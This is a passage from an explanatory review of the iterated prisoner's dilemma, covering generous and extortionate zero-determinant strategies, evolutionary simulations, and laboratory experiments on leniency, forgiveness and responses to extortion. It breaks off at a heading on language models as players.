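At the start, p and q are random, and only one learner in eight has a p − q above 1/2. All the learners therefore do better by cooperating less, so both p and q fall. Forgiveness (q) falls to its minimum for everyone, whether or not their learning rates differ. The outcome then depends on how many learners still have a high p and so would reliably return any cooperation they met.

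If everyone learns at the same rate, the learners' p falls too far during the decline. Few are then reciprocal enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the population ends in constant defection.

If learning rates range from 0.01 to 0.39, the fast learners become defectors before the slow ones have changed much. The slow learners then adjust to opponents who almost never cooperate. How they respond to cooperation makes almost no difference to their payoff, but every act of forgiveness loses points. Among pure defectors, q (the tendency to forgive) falls 999 times as fast as p (the tendency to return cooperation). Slow learners who began with a high p therefore stop forgiving but keep returning cooperation, which makes them close to TFT players.

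These players give the rest a reason to cooperate. Partners with a p above about 1/2 make it worthwhile to raise p, while those below it make it worthwhile to lower p. The most reciprocal players gain the most from raising p, because once two of them start cooperating, they continue for many rounds. As they become more reciprocal, everyone else has more reason to raise p, and eventually even the defectors do.

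Once most partners have a p − q above 1/2, forgiving more also raises a learner's payoff, since it ends feuds. By step 5,800, every learner had the highest possible p, and the average q was 0.41. Forgiveness then rose towards 1/2, which is 1 − c/b, the ceiling for GTFT. At the ceiling, a few of the most forgiving learners began to exploit the others by returning cooperation less often. The others responded by forgiving less, which removed the gain from exploitation. These swings died down, and the population slowly settled at the ceiling instead of starting a new cycle.

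Wolfe and Plotkin checked their explanation by changing the learning rates when forgiveness reached its minimum. Learners who had started with unequal rates still reached GTFT after switching to low, equal ones, and those who had started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to unequal ones. The outcome therefore depends on the mix of p values that remains after forgiveness collapses.

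Unequal rates also let cooperation recover from a disturbance, which it cannot do under equal rates. Wolfe and Plotkin moved randomly chosen learners with unequal rates away from the GTFT equilibrium, and the whole population returned to the highest p in all 500 simulations.

If b is too small relative to c, no spread of learning rates is enough to sustain cooperation. A wider spread lets cooperation survive at somewhat lower ratios of b to c. In populations of 1,000, the outcome is almost entirely predictable from the ratio and the spread, but in populations of ten, the same conditions sometimes lead to cooperation and sometimes to defection. The model also allows only reactive strategies. Players who took their own last move into account as well could use more exploitative ones.

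Random variation can have the same effect as unequal rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the strategies of learners with equal rates, the population also ended up close to GTFT. Two such learners who played only each other still ended in mutual defection.

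## Why can generous players lose each match and still prevail?

Suppose Ann plays generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) against Bob in an endless donation game. Because she forgives some of his defections, in the long run she cooperates at least as often as he does and never earns more than he does. Yet players like her often come to dominate simulated populations. Since 2012, theorists have been able to describe exactly how much such a player concedes and when she concedes too much.

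### A fixed line between two payoffs

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can force a straight-line relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called such strategies zero-determinant, after the matrix algebra in their proof. William Press, a computer scientist, found the first ones by accident. As he recalled in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, his search program kept crashing because he had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false against an equalizer. He took the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

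A shorter proof, which needs no determinants, comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Suppose Ann remembers one round. If she has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 0.7, her probability of cooperating changes by −0.3. If she has just defected and will cooperate with probability 0.2, it changes by +0.2. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her cooperation rate cannot keep rising or falling for ever. Now suppose she chooses her four probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals

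**α × (her payoff in that round) + β × (Bob's payoff in that round) + γ**

for some constants α, β and γ. The average change is zero, so the average payoffs must satisfy α × (Ann's payoff) + β × (Bob's payoff) + γ = 0. Bob's moves determine where on this line the pair ends up, but he cannot move the line.

Ann's choice of line is limited because all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. For example, she can hold Bob's payoff at any value from P to R, but she cannot fix her own. A longer memory does not help Bob. Press and Dyson proved that whatever long-memory strategy he uses, Ann scores exactly what she would against some strategy that remembers only one round.

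### Extortion and generosity

Two families of lines matter here. Let χ be a number greater than 1.

- Extortion: own payoff − P = χ(partner's payoff − P)
- Generosity: own payoff − R = χ(partner's payoff − R)

An extortioner gains χ times as much as the partner over the mutual-defection payoff, while a generous player falls χ times as far short of the mutual-cooperation payoff as the partner does. When χ is 1, the two players earn the same, as they do when one of them plays tit-for-tat (TFT).

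If b = 3 and c = 1, then R = 2 and P = 0. With χ = 2, a generous Ann falls twice as far short of R as Bob does, so when he earns 1.5 per round, she earns 1. Ann can enforce this ratio by playing GTFT with q = 2/7. Bob then earns 1.5 by cooperating in nine rounds out of sixteen, while Ann cooperates in eleven. If he always defects, he earns 0.86 and she loses 0.29. He does best by always cooperating, which gives both of them 2.

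Every GTFT player whose forgiveness q is below the ceiling of 1 − c/b is generous in this sense, with χ = (b − c(1 − q))/(b(1 − q) − c). The value of χ is 1 when q is zero and grows without limit as q approaches the ceiling, where Ann becomes an equalizer.

To enforce an extortion factor of χ = 2, Ann can cooperate with probability 5/7 after Bob cooperates and never after he defects. If he always defects, both earn nothing. If he always cooperates, he earns 1.14 and she earns 2.29, which is more than she would get from mutual cooperation. Bob's best reply is therefore full cooperation here too, though it earns him little more than half of what mutual cooperation would.

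With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann can earn at most 3.73 points a round at χ = 3, while Bob gets 1.91. As Ann gets greedier and χ rises, her maximum approaches 4.33, but Bob's score approaches the 1 point he would get from mutual defection, so he has less and less reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson thought the outcome would depend on what Bob understands. If he keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score, he ends up cooperating fully, as happened in all ten of their simulations at χ = 5. If he realises that Ann could change her strategy, he may hold out for a better deal, even though this lowers both their scores. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if he rejects it.

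### Why winning matches is not enough

In the tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012, a generous zero-determinant program scored high but won few matches, while an extortionate one scored low but won many. Dyson concluded that the extortionate program was better for evolution. But in the usual evolutionary models, players copy those with higher total payoffs, regardless of how many matches they won. The table gives the row player's average points per round, with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2 for both zero-determinant strategies.

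| | Against generous | Against extortioner | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 2 | 0.67 | −0.29 | 2 |
| Extortioner | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.29 |
| Always defect | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 1.33 to 0.67. But when one extortioner joins a group of generous players, it earns 1.33 from each of them, while they earn 2 from each other and 0.67 from the extortioner. In a group of three, everybody averages the same, and in any larger group the generous players average more. In groups of more than three, a lone generous player also does better than the extortioners around it, because extortioners earn nothing from each other. As Sigmund and Nowak put it in the Edge discussion, if two players each make sure to do twice as well as the other, both get nothing.

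Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which newcomers could use any strategy with one round of memory. Extortion was more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer with their parameters. Adami and Hintze used Axelrod's payoffs in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) and also found that extortion does not last in large populations. They considered a way for it to survive, in which players extort only from those who do not share their recognisable tag.

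Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. They earn the same as constant defectors when the two meet, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Generous players cannot, because in the example they would have to make up a fifth of a large population to outscore the defectors. They can, however, invade a population of extortioners from very small numbers. Extortion then has the same role that TFT has in the usual cycle.

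The argument against extortion also fails if extortioners never have to meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living in them as two separate populations, with hosts playing only against symbionts. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average. Adapting slowly helped the hosts because an extortioner whose partner has learned to cooperate can earn even more by always defecting, and a population that adapts quickly switches to defection and loses the partner's cooperation.

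### How generous is too generous?

In a population of N players, a newcomer with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over by luck. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no newcomer has a better chance than that of replacing it. This is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability, because other strategies may still spread by chance.

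They first assume weak selection, in which differences in payoff have only a slight effect on who copies whom. A generous zero-determinant strategy is then robust against every possible strategy, however long its memory, if

**χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)**

The limit on χ is 1.73 in a population of 10 and 1.97 in a population of 100, and it stays below 2 however large the population. The generous strategy in the example has χ = 2, just above the limit.

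The limit is close to 2 because, under weak selection in a large population, a takeover depends on which group earns more when newcomers make up a third of the players. The most dangerous newcomers cooperate fully with each other, earning 2 points each, as residents do among themselves. Suppose χ = 2, and newcomers earn 1.5 from the residents, who earn 1 from them. The newcomers average (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1.5), or 1.67 points, and the residents average (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2), also 1.67. If the residents had χ = 3, they would get only 0.5 from each newcomer and fall behind.

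For GTFT in a large population, this means q must be below (b − c)/(2b + c). With the Harvard payoffs (b = 8, c = 2), that is 1/3, far below the ceiling of 3/4. Between the two limits, Bob still loses by defecting, but a group of newcomers who defect against the residents can come out ahead because the residents lose even more.

Generous strategies can also replace extortionate ones. In any population of N players, where N is greater than two, some generous strategy has a better than 1/N chance of replacing any zero-determinant strategy whose players do not cooperate fully with each other. A neutral strategy would have a 1/N chance. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all began as extortioners, with b = 3 and c = 1, and allowed only zero-determinant strategies. The populations moved to generosity.

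Stewart and Plotkin then let newcomers use any strategy with one round of memory. Except in very small populations, where extortion was common, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is not robust by this definition, and Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that tends to replace it, though their populations also spent a lot of time near WSLS. When they ran contests among a few well-known strategies, the winner depended on the population size, the mutation rate and which strategies took part. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes populations that pass through extortion on the way to generosity and can then lose that generosity.

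### When the payoffs evolve too

The analysis so far holds b and c fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let mutations change a player's payoffs as well as the player's strategy. They assumed that a player who gains more from a partner's cooperation also loses more by cooperating. In the main simulations b = 1.25c + 1.75, and populations of 100 players started at b = 3 and c = 1.

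Cooperation spread at first, as it does with fixed payoffs. Among cooperators, players with higher b and c earn more because b − c is larger, so both values kept rising. But the ratio of b to c fell, and cooperation collapsed. The table shows the trade-off at higher costs, along with the upper limit on forgiveness, 1 − c/b.

| c | b | Payoff from mutual cooperation | b/c | Ceiling on forgiveness |
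|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 26.75 | 6.75 | 1.34 | 0.25 |

The ceiling is the right limit for GTFT in these simulations because selection is strong. A newcomer that earns less than the residents while it is rare almost never spreads far enough to benefit from meeting others using its strategy. As the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) falls, fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting ones are robust. The players thus lost the ability to sustain mutual cooperation as they made it more valuable, and their average payoff often fell.

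Cooperation also collapsed when selection was weak and when payoffs changed more rarely than strategies. The collapse does depend on the trade-off between benefits and costs. If the benefit b can rise while the cost c stays the same, cooperation lasts, and if costs rise faster than benefits, cooperation becomes more common. How benefits and costs are linked in a real case is an empirical question. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of marine bacteria that share molecules for collecting iron, where a mutation that improves uptake of the molecules brings a larger benefit but takes more energy.

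In a further version, a cooperator whose partner defects can recover a fraction α of the benefit. Once cooperation had collapsed, the few remaining cooperators gained from a higher α, so α rose. When α exceeds c/b, cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting in return, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game. Players who took turns cooperating then came to dominate.

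### Partners and rivals

Most well-known strategies are either partner strategies or rival strategies. Partner strategies are fully cooperative equilibria against which nobody can earn more than R. A player with a rival strategy never earns less than the other player.

Among reactive strategies in an endless donation game without errors, the partners are GTFT players whose forgiveness stays within the ceiling. Rivals never forgive (q = 0). A player who cooperates only after the opponent has cooperated cannot cooperate more often than the opponent, and so cannot earn less. Extortioners and constant defectors are therefore rivals. Players of tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) and unconditional cooperators are neither partners nor rivals, because an opponent can earn more than R against them while they earn less than R.

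Generous players never outscore the other player, but some partner strategies can. If Bob defects once against a Grim player and then cooperates forever, the Grim player outscores him by a wide margin. Grim is still a partner strategy because Bob would have done better to keep cooperating.

Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival strategy in an endless game without errors. If the game may end, no strategy can be both. A partner must cooperate in the first round and may never recover the loss if the other player defects. A rival must never be the first to cooperate, so two rivals will defect in every round.

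Partners do well in large populations, in long relationships, when b is high relative to c and when errors are rare. A higher b/c raises the ceiling and so allows more strategies to be partners, but no strategy is a partner if the game is too short to satisfy δ ≥ c/b. Rivals do well in small populations, where lowering someone else's score helps almost as much as raising one's own. In a population of two, whoever wins the match has the higher score, so generosity can only put a player at a disadvantage.

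When players make mistakes, TFT is a poor partner strategy, because two TFT players stop cooperating fully. Players with longer memories can do better. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. A tiny fraction were both partners and rivals, and one of these, CAPRI, is robust at any population size and any ratio of b to c. According to *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, one round of memory is not enough for a strategy to be both a partner and a rival.

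### People facing extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the other player was a program. The payoffs were 50 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, and each type had a mild version (χ = 1.5) and a strong one (χ = 3).

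Against any of the four programs, a participant would have earned the most by always cooperating. If the participant did so, the strongly extortionate program would have made about 37 cents a round and the participant 19, while the strongly generous program and its partner would have made 30 each.

The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous ones. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round while its opponents averaged about 12.8, and the strongly generous program averaged 23.7 while its opponents averaged about 28. The mildly extortionate program earned 20.8 cents and the mildly generous one 23.5. Participants cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with extortionate programs and 68 percent with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion did not cooperate at all, compared with one person in thirty facing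 generosity.

Participants lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the strongly extortionate program, someone who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues read this as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the participants said that a wish for equality had influenced them. Slow learning could also explain low cooperation, but the generous programs were just as hard to work out and gave similar incentives. However, much of the difference in cooperation between the generous and extortionate programs might come simply from a tendency to copy the program's last move. Participants cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent after it had defected, and extortionate programs defect a lot.

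In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether the students knew they were playing against a computer. Extortion did better only when the game was long and the students knew their opponent was a computer. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, where mutual cooperation earns 3. Students cooperated about equally often with both, 68 and 65 percent of the time. When they did not know, the generous program earned more even over 500 rounds, so time to learn was not enough. People seem to accept an unequal split from a machine that they would refuse from a person.

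Human extortioners earned less than generous players in the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, except when the researchers added a €10 bonus for outscoring the other player. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

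Power over the other player can also make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants could replace a co-player with someone who was sitting out and earning nothing. Thirteen of these 29 participants became extortioners, cooperating in 37 percent of rounds while their co-players cooperated in 59 percent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their co-players earned 16.1. Participants who had the same power but did not extort earned 22.1.

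## What do players in experiments do after a defection?

Extortionate programs defect by design, but a lone defection by a partner who usually cooperates is harder to interpret, especially if some moves go wrong by accident. Fudenberg and colleagues studied 384 people at Harvard in that situation, and later experimenters have adapted the team's definitions of leniency and forgiveness.

### The Harvard experiment

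Participants came in groups of 12 to 32 and played about ten matches each, anonymously on computers. Each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, so b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. In these four treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Two further treatments kept b/c at 4 but lowered the error rate to 1/16 or zero.

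The instructions gave the error rate and the continuation probability, and called the moves A and B. Participants were paid according to their points and earned $22 on average. Each new match paired them with someone who had never played them or any of their earlier partners. Nobody could carry a reputation from one match to the next, so leniency could benefit a player only within the same match. Because participants were still learning in the early matches, the economists based most of their analysis on the last four.

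The measure of leniency is how often a player cooperated in the round after the partner defected, when both had cooperated in every earlier round. The measure of forgiveness is how often players went back to cooperating after defecting in the previous round, counting only those who had cooperated in round 1 and had at some point cooperated while the partner defected.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
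|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The article reports leniency at a ratio of 1.5 as 17 percent in the text and 29 percent in a table. Even the higher figure is less than half the rate at a ratio of 2. Always defect is the only equilibrium at 1.5, while the other treatments all have cooperative equilibria, and both leniency and overall cooperation jump between 1.5 and 2. Forgiveness increases only between 2 and 2.5. People apparently needed a higher ratio to resume cooperating after they had started punishing than to overlook a first defection.

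Errors made people more lenient. When b was four times c, participants overlooked 42 percent of first defections in games without errors and at least 66 percent in games with them. They were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, even though accidents were half as common. That difference is only marginally significant, and the similar difference in forgiveness could be due to chance. Overall cooperation was no lower at 1/16 than without errors, and clearly fell only at 1/8.

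The forgiveness figures probably understate people's willingness to forgive, because the measure ignores what the partner does after defecting. A tit-for-tat (TFT) player whose partner defects in every round never returns to cooperation, and so always counts as unforgiving.

### Which strategies did people use?

Counting moves does not show whether a player who overlooked one defection would have overlooked a second. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore listed 20 strategies from the theoretical literature and from participants' descriptions of how they had played. They assumed that each person kept to one strategy in the last four matches, apart from random lapses, and estimated the share of players using each strategy by finding the shares that made the observed choices most likely. In tests on simulated players, the estimates came within four percentage points of the true shares, but the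 method could miss a strategy used by fewer than about 5 percent of people.

The next table groups the eleven strategies that had a significant share in at least one of the four main treatments, with shares given as percentages of participants. Three of these strategies have not been described yet. A tit-for-three-tats (TF3T) player punishes only after three defections in a row, a two-tits-for-one-tat (2TFT) player punishes a single defection for two rounds, and a Grim3 player defects forever after three consecutive rounds that contain a defection.

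| Type of strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 4, errors 1/16 | Ratio 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient and forgiving (TF2T, TF3T, 2TF2T) | 6 | 14 | 33 | 41 | 74 | 0 |
| Lenient but never forgiving (Grim2, Grim3) | 12 | 46 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Forgiving but not lenient (TFT, 2TFT) | 25 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 29 |
| Grim | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
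| Always defect, suspicious TFT | 43 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 10 | 16 |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, nearly half the participants gave a second or third chance and then never cooperated again, even though two players using one such strategy, Grim2, are in equilibrium only when the ratio is at least about 2.6. At a ratio of 4, the typical cooperator was just as patient at first but returned to cooperating after punishing. No single strategy accounted for as many as 30 percent of participants in any of the four main treatments.

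The column without errors is the least reliable, because two people who cooperate from start to finish never show how they would have responded to a defection. Some of the 24 percent classed as unconditional cooperators may have been ready to retaliate. Games with errors are easier to interpret as well as more realistic, because players have to respond to accidental defections.

TFT was much rarer in the noisy treatments than in earlier experiments. When the economists applied their method to two earlier experiments without errors, TFT was the most common cooperative strategy under all but one set of payoffs. About three quarters of the players in those two experiments used strategies that need at most one round of memory, compared with a third in the noisy treatments.

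Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) received no weight in the main treatments, although it is an equilibrium at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. The economists had guessed that people would find it strange to resume cooperation right after both sides had defected. Wedekind and Milinski had earlier concluded that their participants used WSLS because they rarely cooperated after exploiting a partner. But those participants also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which fits a Grim-like strategy better.

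### Longer memory or random forgiveness?

According to Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperation can be an equilibrium at benefit-to-cost ratios of 2 and 2.5 only if players remember at least two rounds. Participants in those treatments cooperated in about half to three fifths of rounds, which the economists take as evidence against models in which players remember only the previous round.

Their claim is true of strategies without a random element, such as TFT and WSLS. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) also needs only one round of memory, and it is an equilibrium when the forgiveness probability q is exactly its maximum, 0.24 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and 0.39 at 2.5. So cooperation with one round of memory was possible in principle, but only in this fragile equilibrium.

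Few participants seem to have played generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). The estimation method would have mistaken GTFT players for tit-for-three-tats (TF3T) players, so the economists repeated the estimation and included random strategies among the candidates. Most of the leniency still came from strategies with longer memory. In the noisy treatments, people's choices also depended on what the partner had done two rounds earlier. The economists found no significant dependence of this kind in the treatment without errors.

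The first table also provides evidence against GTFT. A GTFT player would cooperate with probability q after a first defection, and at least that often after punishing, since the partner might have cooperated in the meantime. Leniency would then be no higher than forgiveness, but it was much higher in every noisy treatment with a cooperative equilibrium. This evidence is weaker than the estimates because a mixture of very generous and very strict players could produce a similar pattern.

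The economists also tested versions of TFT and Grim that ignore a defection only in round 1, and none had a share of participants distinguishable from zero. These strategies would have mostly forgiven deliberate defections in the treatment with a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, assuming that only the 23 percent of participants classed as constant defectors ever defected first on purpose. Under that assumption, a partner's first defection had about a 32 percent chance of being an accident if it came in round 1. The chance rose to 77 percent after one round of mutual cooperation and 96 percent after two.

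### What leniency earned

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how many points each strategy would earn per match against the estimated mix of strategies in each treatment.

| b/c | Best lenient strategy in use | TFT | Grim | Always defect | WSLS | Best unused strategy that opens with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.37 (Grim2) | 2.40 | 3.02 | 3.73 | 0.72 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 9.03 (Grim2) | 8.71 | 8.40 | 8.53 | 6.34 | 9.54 |
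| 2.5 | 14.72 (2TF2T) | 14.64 | 12.33 | 11.33 | 12.05 | 14.87 |
| 4 | 29.67 (TF2T) | 29.01 | 23.99 | 21.04 | 25.36 | 29.73 |

Wherever cooperative equilibria existed, the highest-earning strategy in use was a lenient one. It earned about 6 percent more than constant defection at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and 41 percent more at a ratio of 4, but its lead over TFT never exceeded 4 percent. Matches lasted only about eight rounds, so TFT players had little time to lose much by retaliating against each other, and TFT loses less to the many constant defectors than a more lenient strategy does. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for leniency over Grim and modest evidence for leniency over TFT.

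The last column lists strategies that exploit lenient partners. The best of them defected in round 1 and then played Grim3 at a ratio of 2, or TF2T at ratios of 2.5 and 4. No detectable share of participants used these strategies. The economists suggest that the extra earnings were too small to notice easily, and that opening with a defection and then cooperating does not fit most people's intuitions about cooperation.

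More surprisingly, 23 percent of participants always defected at a ratio of 4, even though this greatly reduced their earnings. Part of the reason is that some people rarely tried cooperating. In that treatment, 16 percent defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds, so they hardly ever saw a partner reward cooperation. Most participants responded to experience, but only a little. They opened with cooperation 72 percent of the time if their previous partner had done so and 65 percent of the time otherwise. The economists found no sign of such a response among those who nearly always defected.

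To test whether lenient players were kinder people, the economists asked participants at the end of each session to divide money between themselves and a stranger. The amount they gave did not predict leniency and did not consistently predict forgiveness. Since lenient strategies also earned well, the economists concluded that people mostly used them out of self-interest.

Camerer, Nave and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Eleven replicated, meaning that the repeated experiment found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The effects in the repeated experiments averaged 66 percent of their original size. The study by Fudenberg and colleagues was one of the eleven, but this does not confirm its estimates of the share of players using each strategy.

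### Giving back slightly more

In the Harvard experiment, each person chose how lenient to be. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, instead fixed the partner's behaviour and measured how people responded. They recruited 205 people in Amsterdam and analysed the choices of 184.

In each of 53 rounds, both players had ten coins and could give away any number of them, so they could cooperate to different degrees. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and one guilder to the other player, which made b twice c. The partner was a computer program that participants were meant to believe was a person. It gave six coins in the first round. After that, a strict version gave as many coins as it had just received, like a TFT player, and a generous version gave one more, up to the maximum of ten.

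In three of the four conditions, the computer took two coins out of a gift in eight of the rounds and told the giver but not the receiver. Participants knew this could happen. The table shows the average number of coins they meant to give.

| Partner | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in the participant's gifts | Noise in the partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
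| Generous | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Participants gave the strict partner two to three fewer coins when there was noise, but noise did not significantly change how much they gave the generous partner. Without noise, the amounts they gave the two partners did not differ significantly. The generous partner also made a better impression, especially when there was noise.

The averages imply that, with noise, the generous partner would also have earned more than the strict one, roughly 7.9 guilders a round against 7.5. Without noise, the strict partner would have earned more, 8.8 guilders against 8.2. These estimates are rough and ignore the coins that the computer removed, which affect both partners about equally. The money was hypothetical, and participants believed that their earnings would improve their chances of winning a book token, which gave them much less reason to exploit a generous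 partner than cash would have. Adding one coin is also a milder concession than a GTFT player makes by forgiving a whole defection.

Generosity may work by ending feuds, as it does between GTFT players, or by changing how people interpret the next accident. In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009) examined the second possibility in two studies using a parcel-delivery game. Noise damaged trust as well as cooperation, and generous or unconditionally cooperative partners limited the damage better than strict partners, who only matched what they received. They argue that returning more than one received shows goodwill in a way that strict matching cannot, so the other player is more likely to see a later shortfall as an accident.

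These partners were all programs that followed one rule. The experiments show that people respond well to generosity, but if everyone could choose a strategy, some might always defect and exploit unconditional cooperators.

### Leniency towards people one could leave

A player with several partners can punish one of them by leaving. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, studied this choice with 384 students in Singapore, who played in groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds. Everyone began linked to everyone else in their group. In each round, some pairs had a chance to cut their link or form a new one. Each player then chose a single move for all current partners, so defecting to punish one partner also hurt the others.

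The computer reversed 15 percent of moves in half of the groups. Half of the groups were slow, meaning that about 9 percent of pairs could change their links each round, and in the fast groups 50 percent could. Players saw each other's last five moves after any reversals. Gallo and colleagues called a player lenient for keeping a link to someone who had cooperated at most once in those five rounds, and forgiving for offering a new link to someone with that record.

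Errors lowered cooperation in both kinds of group. The share of all possible pairs who had a link and both meant to cooperate fell from 25.5 to 14.4 percent in slow groups and from 28.5 to 19.8 percent in fast ones. In the fast groups, errors also made people more lenient and forgiving. The odds of dropping a partner with a bad record fell by an estimated 60 percent or so, and the estimated odds of offering such a person a link more than doubled. In the slow groups neither change was statistically significant. The economists explain that wrongly trusting someone was more serious there, because a player who kept a real defector as a partner might wait a long time for another chance to leave.

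Leniency also kept cooperators from clustering together, an effect that cannot arise between two players. Without errors, people in the fast groups who had cooperated in round 1 ended up with more links to one another than chance would produce. With errors they did not, because cooperators more often kept defectors as partners. Errors also made people slower to defect in response to their partners' defections. They made players with a good record more likely to defect, presumably because others could not tell whether a defection was deliberate.

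Gallo and colleagues varied the error rate, not leniency itself, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of leniency on cooperation from the effect of the accidents. The Harvard results at an error rate of 1/8 would also lead us to expect an overall drop in cooperation at 15 percent. But the network results give a reason why patience that helps a pair might harm a group.

### What theory predicts and what it misses

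The Harvard participants cooperated where cooperation can be an equilibrium in theory, but they did not use the strategy that many evolutionary models favour. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023), a review of experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, found this pattern across the literature. Theoretical models accurately describe the conditions under which people cooperate, such as the increase in cooperation when the benefit or the chance of another round is higher. In games without a known last round, however, the models are less successful at predicting which strategies people use.

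Evolutionary simulations often end with WSLS, but players in experiments most often use TFT or one of its variants, Grim, or always defect. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may find it hard to recognise a WSLS player's intentions, because the player returns to cooperation only after both sides have defected. Lenient strategies become more common when there are errors or when mutual cooperation pays more. Some studies that looked for longer memory found that strategies with one round of memory were enough to describe what people did, while others found that people preferred a more lenient kind of TFT.

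Theory predicts behavior better when the players know the number of rounds. Many participants then decide in advance how long to cooperate, but if their partner defects before that point, they defect for the rest of the game. This strategy is neither lenient nor forgiving. In experiments with more than a few rounds, cooperation usually lasts until three or four rounds before the end, and practice hardly shortens it. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and on the last days cooperation still remained high until round eight.

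The review also explains why all such findings need some caution. Researchers can ask people to state a strategy in advance, which gives a clear answer but forces people to be more consistent than they usually are. Or researchers can infer strategies from choices, as the Harvard economists did, but then they can find only the strategies they chose to test for. The Harvard economists estimated that participants departed from the strategy assigned to them in roughly one choice in ten, in addition to the errors made by the computer.

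### Language models as players

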